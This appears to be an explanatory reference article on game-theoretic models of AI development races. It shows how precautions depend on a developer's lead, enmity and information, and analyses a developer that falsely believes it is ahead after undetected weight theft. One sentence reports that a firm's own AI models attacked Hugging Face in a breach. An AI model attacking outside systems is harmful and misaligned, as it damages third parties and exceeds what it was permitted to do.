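# AI race models in which competitors are wrong about who is ahead

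## Racing, safety and the difference between not knowing and being wrong

AI race models are mathematical models of competition between developers of artificial intelligence. Each developer can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions, and the chance of a disaster depends on how careful the winner was. Researchers use the models to find out what makes a race more or less dangerous, and what the developers know about each other matters a good deal. A developer may be unsure how far along its rivals are, or it may be sure and mistaken. The standard models cover only the first case.

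Suppose a developer believes it is a year ahead of its closest rival and decides to spend that year on safety. It tests its newest model at length, tightens its security and delays the next training run. But some weeks earlier, the rival copied the model's weights, the trained parameters that contain everything the model has learned, without the developer noticing. The two now have the same model, while the developer still plans as if it were a year ahead. The rival knows that the lead is gone and that the developer is unaware of this.

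The case is hypothetical, but its parts are plausible. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, estimated that the US led China in AI by about eight months. It argued that a larger lead would let US companies move computing power from automated AI research to security and to alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. It also judged that AI companies cannot currently stop well-resourced states from stealing their models' weights. Developers do sometimes accept delays for the sake of safety. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on the security of its weights. In the fictional scenario AI 2027, China steals the weights of the leading American project after falling behind in software. The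 research institute RAND counts at least one known case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, though such a count would miss undetected thefts.

### Speed against safety

Racing leaves developers less time for safety precautions. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two of work on alignment, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, firms in a neck-and-neck race are likely to feel pressure to release models faster and skip prudent safety measures.

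In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned this tension into a model that later researchers have extended and whose terms are the usual ones. A team's capability is how fast it could build the technology if it took no precautions. The lead, written Δ, is the difference in capability between two teams. Each team picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A higher level slows the team down more, and the level equals the probability that the team's system causes no disaster if the team wins. A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. A disaster gives everyone 0. A team whose rival wins safely gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

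A team's best response is the safety level that gives it the highest expected payoff, given what it expects the others to do. The teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium when each team's choice is a best response to what the others actually choose.

Suppose, for example, that full precautions would take 30 months and one developer leads another by 12, a lead of 12/30, or 0.4. Enmity is 0.8, and both developers know all of this. The leader can then take 15 months of precautions, a safety level of 0.5, without being overtaken. The rival starts 12 months behind, so to win it would have to limit its precautions to just under 3 months, a safety level just below 0.1. Winning that way would be worth slightly less than 0.1 to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, so the rival does not overtake. If the leader took 18 months of precautions, the rival could win with almost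 6 months of its own. Winning would then be worth nearly 0.2 to the rival, compared with 0.12 for staying behind, so it would overtake.

In equilibrium, the leader takes 15 months and the rival 3. They would finish together, and in the model, the more capable team wins ties. If the leader slowed down any further, it would lose. Armstrong and colleagues show that, in general, the leader's safety level is the lead divided by enmity, Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 6 months, the safety level would be only 0.25, and with no lead it would be zero.

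Everything in the example depends on the 12 months. This sets race models apart from the prisoner's dilemma, the comparison in the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma played once, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so information about the other player is useless to it. In a race model, how much safety a developer should choose depends on the size of its lead, and it has to decide based on what it believes that lead to be.

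Not everyone accepts the trade-off in this form. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures would affect that race too little to matter, so little that it is unclear whether they would help or hurt. In the example, full precautions might then take 3 months instead of 30, and a developer a year ahead could take all of them even if it had misjudged its lead by a few months. Carelessness can also slow a developer down. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had to pause model training because of a breach in July 2026, in which its own models attacked the AI firm Hugging Face. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that responsible practices attract recruits and so push competitors to copy them. The basic model leaves out both effects, because its precautions can only slow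 a team down. It also assumes a finish line. Anthropic objects to the word "race" for this reason, as it expects a continuing contest that neither side conclusively wins.

These are fair objections to claims about how much a race reduces safety. They weaken the point about beliefs less, because that point assumes only that a developer's caution depends to some degree on where it thinks its rivals are.

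### What the teams know

The models use three information conditions. Under no information, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that organisations know what resources and knowledge they have, but not how hard AI is to build or which approach will work. Under private information, each team knows only its own capability. Under public information, every team knows every team's capability.

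In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager apply the same three conditions to two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. They regard the no-information condition as a lower bound, since real states usually have at least some idea of how to build the technology.

No team believes anything false in any of the three conditions, even though the conditions seem to cover everything from total ignorance to full knowledge. Capabilities are drawn at random from a range that every team knows, so a team that cannot see its rival's capability still knows the correct odds.

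### Uncertain, informed or mistaken

An uncertain developer will often guess wrong, even when the probabilities it assigns are correct. Suppose a developer correctly gives its rival a 10% chance of having caught up. If the rival turns out to be level, the developer has been unlucky, but its belief was sound, and it chose its precautions with that possibility in mind. The owner in the opening case is confident of a 12-month lead when the lead is zero. Its belief is false, and it made no allowance for a level rival. A third developer, accurately informed, would know that the lead is zero and act on that.

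An uncertain developer also has a reason to find out more. If it would act differently on learning that its rival was level, the answer is worth paying for. A developer that is already certain sees an investigation as a waste of money, and evidence it comes across by chance also changes its mind less. Suppose a developer finds a clue that is ten times more likely if a theft has happened than if it has not. By Bayes' rule, the clue raises a 10% suspicion to about 53%, but it raises a suspicion of 1 in 10,000 only to about 1 in 1,000, which few managers would act on. Such confidence comes in degrees. A developer that puts the chance of theft at 2% when the true figure is 40% is between uncertainty and confident error, and correction is slowest for developers that are the most confident in their error.

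In the standard models, the teams share an understanding of who knows what, so no team is surprised by what another knows or doesn't know. After one team secretly steals from another, however, the thief knows both the true lead and what the victim believes it to be, and can plan around the difference.

Undetected theft undermines the usual reasoning about equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach a Nash equilibrium in steps, each cutting safety a little in response to the others' cuts. That requires each team to learn of the others' cuts, or at least to expect them. A developer that does not know it has been robbed will keep giving its best response to a rival 12 months behind, even though the gap is now smaller. Each side may be doing what is best given its beliefs, but because one of those beliefs is false, the result need not be an equilibrium of the actual race.

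Conflict researchers already study mistaken beliefs. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a branch of research on how states go wrong by being too optimistic about winning a war, or too pessimistic about why a rival is building up arms. They place their own model in a different branch, which studies uncertainty about rivals' capabilities.

### Two directions of error

Let Δ be a developer's true lead and Δ̂ the lead it believes it has. The owner in the opening case has a false lead, with Δ̂ = 12 months and Δ = 0. A developer can also have a false deficit, where it believes it is level or behind when it is ahead. It can make either error by misjudging its own progress or its rival's, since the lead is the difference between them. A developer can also be wrong only about the size of its lead, as when it believes it is 12 months ahead but is 3 months ahead.

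A developer that wrongly believes it is ahead may take time it does not have and lose to someone less careful, while one that wrongly believes it is behind may drop precautions it had time to take. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state which overestimates its rival may put too much into speed and so raise the risk. They recall Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Experimental evidence weakly supports this pattern. In an exploratory analysis, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) found that people who were behind chose unsafe development more often than people who were ahead. These players really were behind or ahead, so the result only suggests what a mistaken belief about position would do.

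Both developers can be wrong at once. If each believes it is behind, both will hurry, although at most one of them can be right.

### Worse for whom

Three obvious measures for judging whether one state of information is worse than another are disaster risk, who wins, and each side's own payoff. Disaster risk is one minus the winner's safety level, averaged over the possible winners. It is what matters to people outside the race, who would suffer from a disaster without sharing in the prize. Who wins matters to anyone who prefers one developer or country to another. Each side's payoff combines the other two measures in proportions that depend on enmity.

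The three can conflict. The table covers four possible endings to a race between an owner and a rival, with enmity at 0.8 as before.

| How the race ends | Disaster risk | Owner's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner wins at safety 0.5 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Owner wins at safety 0.1 | 90% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Rival wins at safety 0.8 | 20% | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Rival wins at safety 0.1 | 90% | 0.02 | 0.10 |

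A careful rival's victory at a safety level of 0.8 is much safer for the world than the owner's victory at 0.5, but it reduces the owner's payoff by two thirds. The owner still does better by losing to that rival than by winning at 0.1. Adding the two payoffs together would hide these differences, because the sum is always (2 − e) times the winner's safety level, here 1.2 times, and so only repeats what disaster risk already shows. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a similar average, in which every team is equally likely to win and the expected payoff rises in step with expected safety. That is reasonable when the teams are alike, but after a theft one team knows something that the other does not, so each side's payoff needs its own column.

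The comparison also needs a baseline, because "no information" could mean two things. The owner in the opening case knows its own capability. Without its false belief about the rival, it would have private information, meaning that it would know its own capability and have accurate odds about everyone else's. In the no-information condition, it would not know its own capability either.

Being wrong may not always be worse than not knowing, even though it is further from the truth, because in these models the truth can itself do harm. Armstrong and colleagues found the race safest when no team knew any team's capability, including its own, and two developers who correctly learn that they are level have every reason to drop their precautions. If one of them wrongly believes it is ahead, at least that developer stays careful, though it may not be the one that wins. Whether wrong information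 is worse than none therefore has to be worked out separately for the developer that is wrong, its rival and everyone else.

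## Static models in which teams may be ignorant but are never wrong

Measuring the harm from a wrong belief requires knowing how the race goes when every belief is correct. Armstrong and colleagues worked this out for a race that the best performer always wins, and Emery-Xu and colleagues later added luck. Both models are static, meaning that each team chooses its safety level once, without seeing the others' choices.

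### Score, capability and precautions

In the original model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and µ, and then chooses a safety level s. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins.

The subtraction means that capability and safety share a unit. A team gains 1 point by going from full precautions to none. In the earlier example, where full precautions took 30 months, a point equals 30 months, and µ = 2 would mean that the fastest possible team is 60 months ahead of the slowest. So µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. As µ approaches 0, the teams become equally capable, the outcome depends only on their precautions, and in equilibrium no team takes any.

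With the same payoffs as before, winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es.

Suppose a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε. It wins some races it would have lost, and gains es each time. In the races it would have won anyway, the probability of disaster rises by ε. Nothing changes in the races it still loses, because only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster. When the team does not know exactly where its rivals stand, these two effects must cancel in equilibrium, or the team could do better by changing its safety level slightly. The size of each effect depends on what the team knows.

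### No information

Teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, are all in the same position, and they all choose the same safety level. Each wins with probability 1/n. A cut of ε raises that probability by ε/µ: the wider the range of capabilities, the less often two teams are so close that a small cut reverses their order. The gain is es × ε/µ and the cost is ε × 1/n. These are equal when

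s = µ/(en),

with a maximum of 1. Disaster risk is 1 − s. Two teams with maximum enmity and µ = 1 would take half of full precautions. They would take full precautions if µ were twice as large or enmity half as large, and only a quarter if there were four teams instead of two.

### Private information

A team that knows its own capability, x, can adjust its precautions accordingly. Suppose each of two teams sets its safety level at a fixed fraction k of its capability. Each team's score is then (1 − k)x, so the more capable team always wins, and a team with capability x wins with probability x/µ.

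If this team cuts its safety level by ε, its score rises as much as if it had gained ε/(1 − k) in capability, and its chance of winning rises by ε/((1 − k)µ). Each extra win is worth e times its safety level, or ekx. The cost of the cut is ε times the chance of winning anyway, or εx/µ. Setting gain equal to cost gives ek = 1 − k, so k = 1/(1 + e). The same reasoning for n teams gives

s = x/(en − e + 1),

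again up to a maximum of 1.

With maximum enmity this is the same problem as a first-price sealed-bid auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Capability corresponds to the bidder's valuation of the item, the score to the bid, and the safety level to the winner's profit. Two bidders whose valuations are uniformly distributed from zero each bid half their valuation, and two teams likewise each choose a safety level equal to half their capability.

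A weak team takes few precautions here because it rarely wins and so loses little by cutting safety. Less obviously, a middling team also takes fewer precautions than it would with no information. Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2. A team with capability 1 is exactly average and wins half the time, just like a team with no information. Yet its safety level is 0.5, whereas the team with no information takes full precautions. Under no information, everyone takes the same precautions, so scores vary as widely as capabilities do, over a range of 2. Under private information, stronger teams use part of their advantage to take more precautions, which narrows the range of scores to 1. A team that cuts safety slightly therefore overtakes twice as many possible rivals as it would under no information.

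### Public information

When everyone knows everyone's capability, only the top two teams matter. Let the leader's safety level be S. The second team trails by Δ, so to win it must choose a level below S − Δ. Its payoff from winning would be just under S − Δ, while staying behind gives it (1 − e)S. Overtaking pays only if

S − Δ > (1 − e)S, which is the same as S > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore raise its safety level to at most Δ/e. At that point the laggard would have to give up Δ of safety to win, and the extra risk of disaster would cancel out its gain from coming first. At maximum enmity the laggard gets nothing from a rival's success, so it would undercut any leader whose safety level exceeded its lead. At lower enmity the laggard gets some benefit from a rival's success and would lose it in a disaster, so the leader can set its safety level above its lead without being undercut.

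Emery-Xu and colleagues give the laggard's own level as (1 − e)Δ/e. This level makes the two scores equal, as in the earlier example with a 12-month lead, and stops the leader from slowing down.

Other pairs of choices are also Nash equilibria of this game. In the example, the leader could take 12 months of precautions and the laggard none. The leader would lose if it took any more, and the laggard could not win whatever it did. But the laggard gains nothing by skipping precautions, and only makes the leader less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a good reason to set such cases aside, proving that once luck plays any part there is exactly one equilibrium, which approaches Δ/e as the role of luck shrinks toward zero.

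Enmity matters as much as the lead in this formula. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* analyses another method, in which developers promise to donate part of any enormous profits they make. If they pledged half, and considered a donation 40% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. A leader 12 months ahead could then take 24 months of precautions instead of 15.

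### Which condition is safest

Finding the overall disaster risk requires averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, the no-information formula gives s = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so the risk is zero.

With private information, the more capable team wins. Each team's capability is drawn at random from 0 to µ, so the higher of the two averages 2µ/3, or 4/3 when µ = 2. The winner's safety level is half its capability, so it averages 2/3, and the average disaster risk is 1/3, or 33%.

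With public information the winner's safety depends on the gap. Small gaps are more common than large ones: for two teams, the probability density of a gap Δ is 2(µ − Δ)/µ². A gap of e or more allows full precautions, so only smaller gaps add to the risk. Disaster risk is therefore the integral, from Δ = 0 to Δ = e, of

(1 − Δ/e) × 2(µ − Δ)/µ².

When µ is at least e, this equals e/µ − e²/(3µ²). With e = 1 and µ = 2, it is 1/2 − 1/12, or about 42%.

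If both numbers are halved, to e = 0.5 and µ = 1, private information becomes riskier than public information. No information still gives a risk of zero. Under private information, the winner's capability averages 2/3 and it sets its safety level to its capability divided by 1.5, so safety averages 4/9 and the risk rises to 56%. Under public information, the risk stays at 42% because it depends only on the ratio of e to µ. The table adds three other cases for two teams.

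| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | Risk, no information | Risk, private | Risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

Armstrong and colleagues call the teams' knowledge an information hazard because no information is always the safest condition in their model. Of the other two conditions, private information is safer than public at maximum enmity, but public information can be safer when enmity and µ are both low.

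For large µ, public information is much more dangerous than private information. A winner with private information takes risks only if its own capability is low, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. With n teams, the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ. A winner with public information takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, however capable both are, and the chance of that shrinks only in proportion to 1/µ. This is why the risk in the last row of the table is 1% with private information and 10% with public information.

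Adding competitors usually raises the risk. With e = 1 and µ = 2, going from two teams to five raises it from 0% to 60% under no information, and to 67% under each of the other information conditions. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which uses a static model of market structure, also finds that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, however, more teams can lower the risk under private information when capability matters a great deal, because a weak winner becomes less likely. At e = 0.5 and µ = 6, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

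### Adding luck

In all of this the highest score wins for certain, which Emery-Xu and colleagues regard as a strong assumption. Research involves luck, and a team that is slightly behind may still make the discovery first. Their model keeps the same capabilities, precautions and payoffs but replaces the rule for winning with a logistic contest function. If the two scores are kᵢ and kⱼ, team i wins with probability

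1/(1 + exp(−m(kᵢ − kⱼ))).

The number m, called decisiveness, sets how strongly the scores determine who wins. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the team with the higher score becomes certain to win, and the model turns into Armstrong and colleagues' model. For values in between, a team's chance of winning depends on how much better its score is. With full precautions at 30 months and m = 6, a team whose score is 3 months better wins 65% of the time, and one whose score is 12 months better wins 92% of the time. At m = 10 those chances are 73% and 98%.

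Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when nobody yet knows which approach will work, and high when the technology is a new version of something that already exists. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses the same kind of function, dividing the lead by a measure of technological uncertainty that corresponds to 1/m. In its model, countries choose only between racing and a moratorium.

Luck changes the calculation under public information, since a small cut in precautions no longer guarantees victory. Let P be the leader's probability of winning, and write s₁ and s₂ for the safety levels of the leader and the laggard. If neither is at its maximum, the best responses satisfy

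m(1 − P)(s₁ − (1 − e)s₂) = 1 and mP(s₂ − (1 − e)s₁) = 1.

For two equally capable teams, P is 1/2 and both conditions reduce to s = 2/(em), capped at 1. For unequal teams there is no such simple formula, but one can solve the equations numerically. These are the results at enmity 0.8 for equal teams and for a leader 12 months ahead.

| Decisiveness (m) | Level teams: safety of each | Level teams: disaster risk | 12-month lead: safety of leader and laggard | Leader's chance of winning | 12-month lead: disaster risk |
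|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No luck | 0 | 100% | 0.50 and 0.10 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.50 and 0.23 | 78% | 56% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.69 and 0.44 | 67% | 39% |

A little luck makes the level race much safer, because neither team can be sure of winning by being slightly less careful than the other. It makes the unequal race slightly more dangerous at first, because the trailing team, which is less careful, now sometimes wins. With more luck, both races become safer.

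### Two effects of learning where a rival stands

According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, revealing capabilities can lead teams to compete less if they discover they are far apart, or to abandon precautions in order to win if they discover they are close. If capabilities are uniformly distributed, the gap between two teams is under a tenth of the range in 19% of races and over half of it in 25%, so neither discovery is unusual.

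Learning that it is far behind can make a team more careful. Suppose that enmity is 0.8 and a team has a capability of 0.1. In the model without luck, where the higher score always wins, a team that knows only its own capability sets its safety level at 0.1/1.8, or about 0.06. It is probably losing, and cutting precautions might matter only in the few races where its rival is nearly as weak. If it learns that the rival is at least 0.8 ahead, its equilibrium safety level rises to 0.2. This extra care has no effect on the outcome, because the laggard never runs its system. In a model where luck also affects who wins, the laggard sometimes does run its system, so its extra care matters.

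Luck also weakens the harmful effect. Under public information, the two teams' scores are nearly level in equilibrium, so the leader's chance of winning falls quickly once luck enters. Cutting precautions then does less to secure a win, and both teams become more careful. Under private information, the scores are usually further apart, so a little luck changes behaviour less. As luck matters more, safety improves faster under public information than under private information.

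In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main comparison, which sets e at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public information is riskier than private information when m is above about 6 and safer when m is lower. This threshold is specific to those settings. If luck is removed entirely and the other settings stay the same, the two conditions are equally risky, as the table of risks for two teams shows. These results considerably qualify the information-hazard claim, because whether it helps for rivals to learn each other's capabilities depends on how decisive the race is.

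Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that having no information is never riskier than having private information, even when luck is added to the model. In the no-information formula, luck in effect divides the safety level by a number below 1, the probability that a rival's capability, adjusted for luck, falls between 0 and µ. At e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44, the resulting disaster risk is about 1% when m = 5, 11% when m = 10, and 20% without luck.

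Greater decisiveness usually means greater risk in the other two conditions as well. Under private information, the researchers prove this whenever the risk is not already zero. Under public information, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than one that is close to a coin toss. In their simulations, the risk rises steeply with m, then declines slightly once m exceeds about 20.

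Real developers know something about their own capability, so the comparison between private and public information matters more for policy, but the theory gives no single answer on that comparison.

### When the loser's precautions also matter

So far only the winner could cause a disaster, but a team that eventually loses may also run dangerous tests along the way. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making overall safety a weighted average of the teams' safety levels, with weight γ on the winner's and 1 − γ on the loser's. The weight γ ranges from 1 (only the winner matters) down to 0.5 (both matter equally).

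They find that risk rises as the loser's weight grows, and give two reasons. First, part of the benefit of a team's precautions goes to its rival if the rival wins, so safety becomes a public good and each team takes fewer precautions. Second, the loser is usually the less capable team and often the less careful one, and its carelessness now adds to the overall risk.

Under no information, the formula for the safety level gains an extra factor of γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e). For two teams with e = 1, µ = 2 and no luck, giving both teams equal weight lowers the safety level from 1 to 0.5 and raises the disaster risk from zero to 50%. Ignorance is therefore not enough to make a race safe, even in the setting where it looked best. For public information, Emery-Xu and colleagues relied on simulations with m at 5 and 10, which showed the same tendency.

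### A shared and correct prior

In both models, all teams start from the same correct probabilities. Economists call a shared starting point a common prior, which each player updates on whatever that player has learned. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists assume a common prior almost everywhere, when they readily accept that people have their own preferences.

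A correct common prior rules out systematic error, even in models where players choose what to reveal. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026), a laboratory that has found a dangerous capability decides whether to publish a warning, and a rival then decides whether to speed up. The warning proves the danger but not how advanced the laboratory is. Advanced laboratories lose more if the rival speeds up, so they publish less often. Suppose 60% of laboratories with such a finding are advanced, but only 40% of those that publish are. A rival that sees a warning works this out and believes there is a 40% chance that the laboratory is advanced. It may speed up in response to a laboratory that turns out not to be advanced, but the probability it assigned was correct.

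This framework can treat false beliefs as bad luck if developers know how often they occur. Suppose that an undetected theft happens in 1% of races and that every developer knows this. An owner that is 99% sure of its lead is then correct about the odds, and is unlucky in the 1% of races with a theft. The approach fails if developers put the chance of theft at 1% when it is 40%. Even when they have the odds right, the average risk over all races is a poor guide to the risk in the few with a theft, which is what the owner and everyone else would want to know once a theft had occurred.

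Emery-Xu and colleagues mention espionage, but only as one way a race might come to have public information, since states that cannot keep secrets all know each other's capabilities. A secret theft, by contrast, informs only the thief. They leave modeling the choice to spy to future work. They also suggest studying states that have private information about how decisive the race is, because a state that did not believe the race was decisive might still cut corners if it thought its rival did. Their historical examples include the missile gap of the 1950s, when American estimates were wrong and not just uncertain, but their model does not include such mistaken beliefs.

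The finding that information raises risk therefore does not directly apply to false beliefs. It compares teams that know more with teams that know less, and all of them are right about the odds. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) likewise defines information hazards as risks from spreading true information. A false belief does not necessarily make the race safer in the way a lack of information does, because the benefit of ignorance in these models depends on how the ignorant team behaves. A team with no information hedges between being ahead and being behind, and it expects its rivals to do the same. A team with a false belief does not hedge. If it is sure of its lead and thinks its rival sees the same gap, it follows the public-information rule and sets its safety level at Δ̂/e, where Δ̂ is the lead it believes it has rather than the true lead.

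## What a false lead does in the same models

Since the 1970s, game theorists have studied contests in which one player is mistaken and another may know it.

### Players in different games

In an ordinary game-theoretic model, the players agree about what game they are playing. Bennett dropped that assumption and gave each player its own game, which might leave out some of the other players' options or get their preferences wrong. *Hypergame Theory* (Kovach, Gibson and Lamont, 2015) credits him with coining the word "hypergame" in 1977 for such a collection of games. Each player does what is rational in the game it believes it is playing. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) likens one classic application, the fall of France in 1940, to rock-paper-scissors with one player who does not know that scissors exist. Hypergame theorists call the unexpected result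 a strategic surprise.

In a first-level hypergame, the players see different games and none of them knows it, while in a second-level hypergame at least one player knows that their views differ. An undetected theft of model weights belongs to the second level, because the thief knows the owner is mistaken. *Hypergames 101* points out that a hypergame can look just like an ordinary game to someone inside it, and here the owner thinks it is in an ordinary race with a 12-month lead.

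The race models in which teams are uncertain are Bayesian games, where players assign probabilities to whatever they do not know. *Hypergames and Bayesian Games* (Sasaki and Kijima, 2012) shows how to rewrite any hypergame as a Bayesian game. A team that wrongly believes its rival is 12 months behind becomes a player that assigns probability 1 to that belief. Standard race models assume that all the players' probabilities follow from a single distribution by Bayes' rule, but the probabilities in the rewritten game need not. *Informational Aspects of a Class of Subjective Games of Incomplete Information* (Teneketzis and Castanon, 1987) shows that a one-shot game in which each player has its own model of the game has different properties from the corresponding Bayesian game. This is another reason not to apply results about uncertain teams to mistaken ones.

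Bennett and Dando (1982), in *The arms race as a hypergame*, argued that many faulty decisions come from asking the wrong question rather than from incompetent analysis. That fits the owner in the opening case, which may correctly calculate how much safety a 12-month lead allows without asking whether it still has that lead.

### How the thief wins

The calculation below is this reference's own. It extends the public-information model with two teams, at first without luck.

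The victim follows the public-information rule and sets its safety level at Δ̂/e, up to a maximum of 1. The thief knows that the true lead is only Δ. To win, it needs the higher score, so its safety level has to be below

Δ̂/e − Δ.

The thief has no reason to go much lower, because any further cut would only make a disaster more likely once it had won. It therefore picks a level just below this limit, and its payoff from winning is just below Δ̂/e − Δ too. If it stayed behind, the victim would win at a safety level of Δ̂/e, which is worth (1 − e)Δ̂/e to the thief. The difference between the two is

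(Δ̂/e − Δ) − (1 − e)Δ̂/e = Δ̂ − Δ.

So the thief gains by overtaking whenever Δ̂ exceeds Δ, and its gain equals the size of the victim's error. (If Δ̂ is above e, the victim is already taking full precautions and the gain is e − Δ.)

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that enmity is 0.8 and full precautions take 30 months. The victim believes it is 12 months ahead, a lead of 0.4, but the theft has closed the gap. The victim takes 15 months of precautions, a safety level of 0.5. The thief has the same model and needs to be only slightly faster, so it takes just under 15 months and wins. Disaster risk is 50%, as it would have been without the theft, but the victim's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the thief's rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

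The theft does not make the race more dangerous, because the rival no longer has to give up nearly all its precautions to win. The victim is moving slowly, so the rival can be just as careful and still compete. A thief that improves on the stolen model can be even more careful. If it were really 3 months ahead, it could take almost 18 months of precautions and still win, and the risk would fall to 40%.

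### Wrong, missing and true information

If both teams knew they were tied, neither would take any precautions and the risk would be 100%. With no information, the risk also depends on the range of capabilities. If µ is 1, so that the strongest possible team is 30 months ahead of the weakest, each team chooses a safety level of 1/(2 × 0.8), or 0.625, and the risk is 37.5%.

| After a complete theft | Victim's safety | Thief's safety | Disaster risk | Victim's payoff | Thief's payoff |
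|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team knows any capability | 0.625 | 0.625 | 37.5% | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Victim believes it leads by 0.4, thief knows the truth | 0.5 | just under 0.5 | 50% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Both know they are tied | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

In this example, wrong information is worse for the world than no information but much better than the truth. The victim would also rather have no information, while the thief does best when the victim is wrong. But even the victim does better with its false belief than if both teams knew they were tied. Disaster would then be certain, which is worth nothing to the victim, while losing to a fairly careful rival is worth something.

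The result in the middle row depends on the size of the false lead. The disaster risk is 1 − Δ̂/e after a complete theft and 1 − µ/(2e) with no information, so the false lead is safer than no information only if Δ̂ is greater than µ/2. Here that means a believed lead of more than 15 months, and only a quarter of random gaps are that wide.

Under private information, which is the more realistic baseline, an owner with capability x would choose a safety level of x/(1 + e). A thief that knew this would again take almost the same precautions and win. The false lead is safer than private information if Δ̂/e is more than x/(1 + e). At enmity 0.8, this means the owner believes its rival has less than 56% of the owner's capability. With a believed lead of 0.4, this holds for any owner whose capability is below 0.9. For example, an owner with a capability of 0.7 would choose 0.39 under private information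 and 0.5 under the false lead.

If the weaker team always steals everything, disaster risk averaged over all possible gaps between two random teams is 37.5% with no information, 59% with a false lead, 63% with private information and 100% when both know the truth. An owner with a false lead is therefore more dangerous than one that knows neither team's capability, but usually a little less dangerous than one that is uncertain only about its rival's.

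### Who knows about the mistake

The risk after a complete theft is 50% only if the thief knows the victim has noticed nothing. If the thief wrongly assumes the victim has discovered the theft, it thinks both sides know they are tied and takes no precautions. The victim still takes 15 months, the thief wins, and the risk is 100%.

This is a first-level hypergame. Trencsenyi (2025), in *Hypergame Rationalisability*, calls such an outcome a weak equilibrium because each player's choice belongs to an equilibrium of its own game, even though the two choices together are not an equilibrium of either game. In a strong equilibrium, the pair of choices would have to be an equilibrium of both games. The thief is careful because it knows the victim is mistaken. A thief that only thought the victim might have noticed would still have a reason to take some precautions, because winning without any is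 worth nothing in this model.

Suppose the victim discovers the theft and keeps quiet. The thief still expects the victim to take 15 months of precautions, so it takes just under 15. The victim can take slightly less than that and win. The risk stays at about 50% and the payoffs swap back. If the victim announced its discovery instead, both teams would know they were tied and would drop all precautions, raising the risk to 100%. Secrecy cannot be relied on for long, because once the thief suspects that the victim knows, it will cut further, the victim will expect this, and both will move towards dropping all precautions, as in a known tie.

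The victim might also get a clue from watching its rival. It expects a laggard 12 months behind to take 3 months of precautions, but the thief takes nearly 15. Kovach and colleagues note that a player in a hypergame may think an opponent irrational when the opponent is acting rationally in a different game. The victim could likewise put the extra precautions down to generosity or poor judgement, or it could ask what game would make them sensible.

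*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models hidden capability as a delay, in which rivals can observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a deployment lag. A longer lag makes it more tempting to break an agreement to slow down, since the firm can build a larger lead before its rivals can respond. This danger is related to that of a false lead, but it concerns how late rivals react rather than how much safety is chosen by a firm that wrongly believes it is ahead.

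### When the theft closes only part of the gap

A thief may get an older model, or lack the computing power to use a new one fully. Suppose the victim is still 6 months ahead after the theft, which is a true lead of 0.2. The table shows what happens for different beliefs the victim might have about its lead, with enmity at 0.8 and a rival that knows both the true lead and the victim's belief.

| Lead the victim believes it has | Winner | Winner's safety | Disaster risk | Victim's payoff | Rival's payoff |
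|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Victim | 0.125 | 87.5% | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 (correct) | Victim | 0.25 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Just over 0.2 | Rival | 0.05 | 95% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | Rival | 0.175 | 82.5% | 0.035 | 0.175 |
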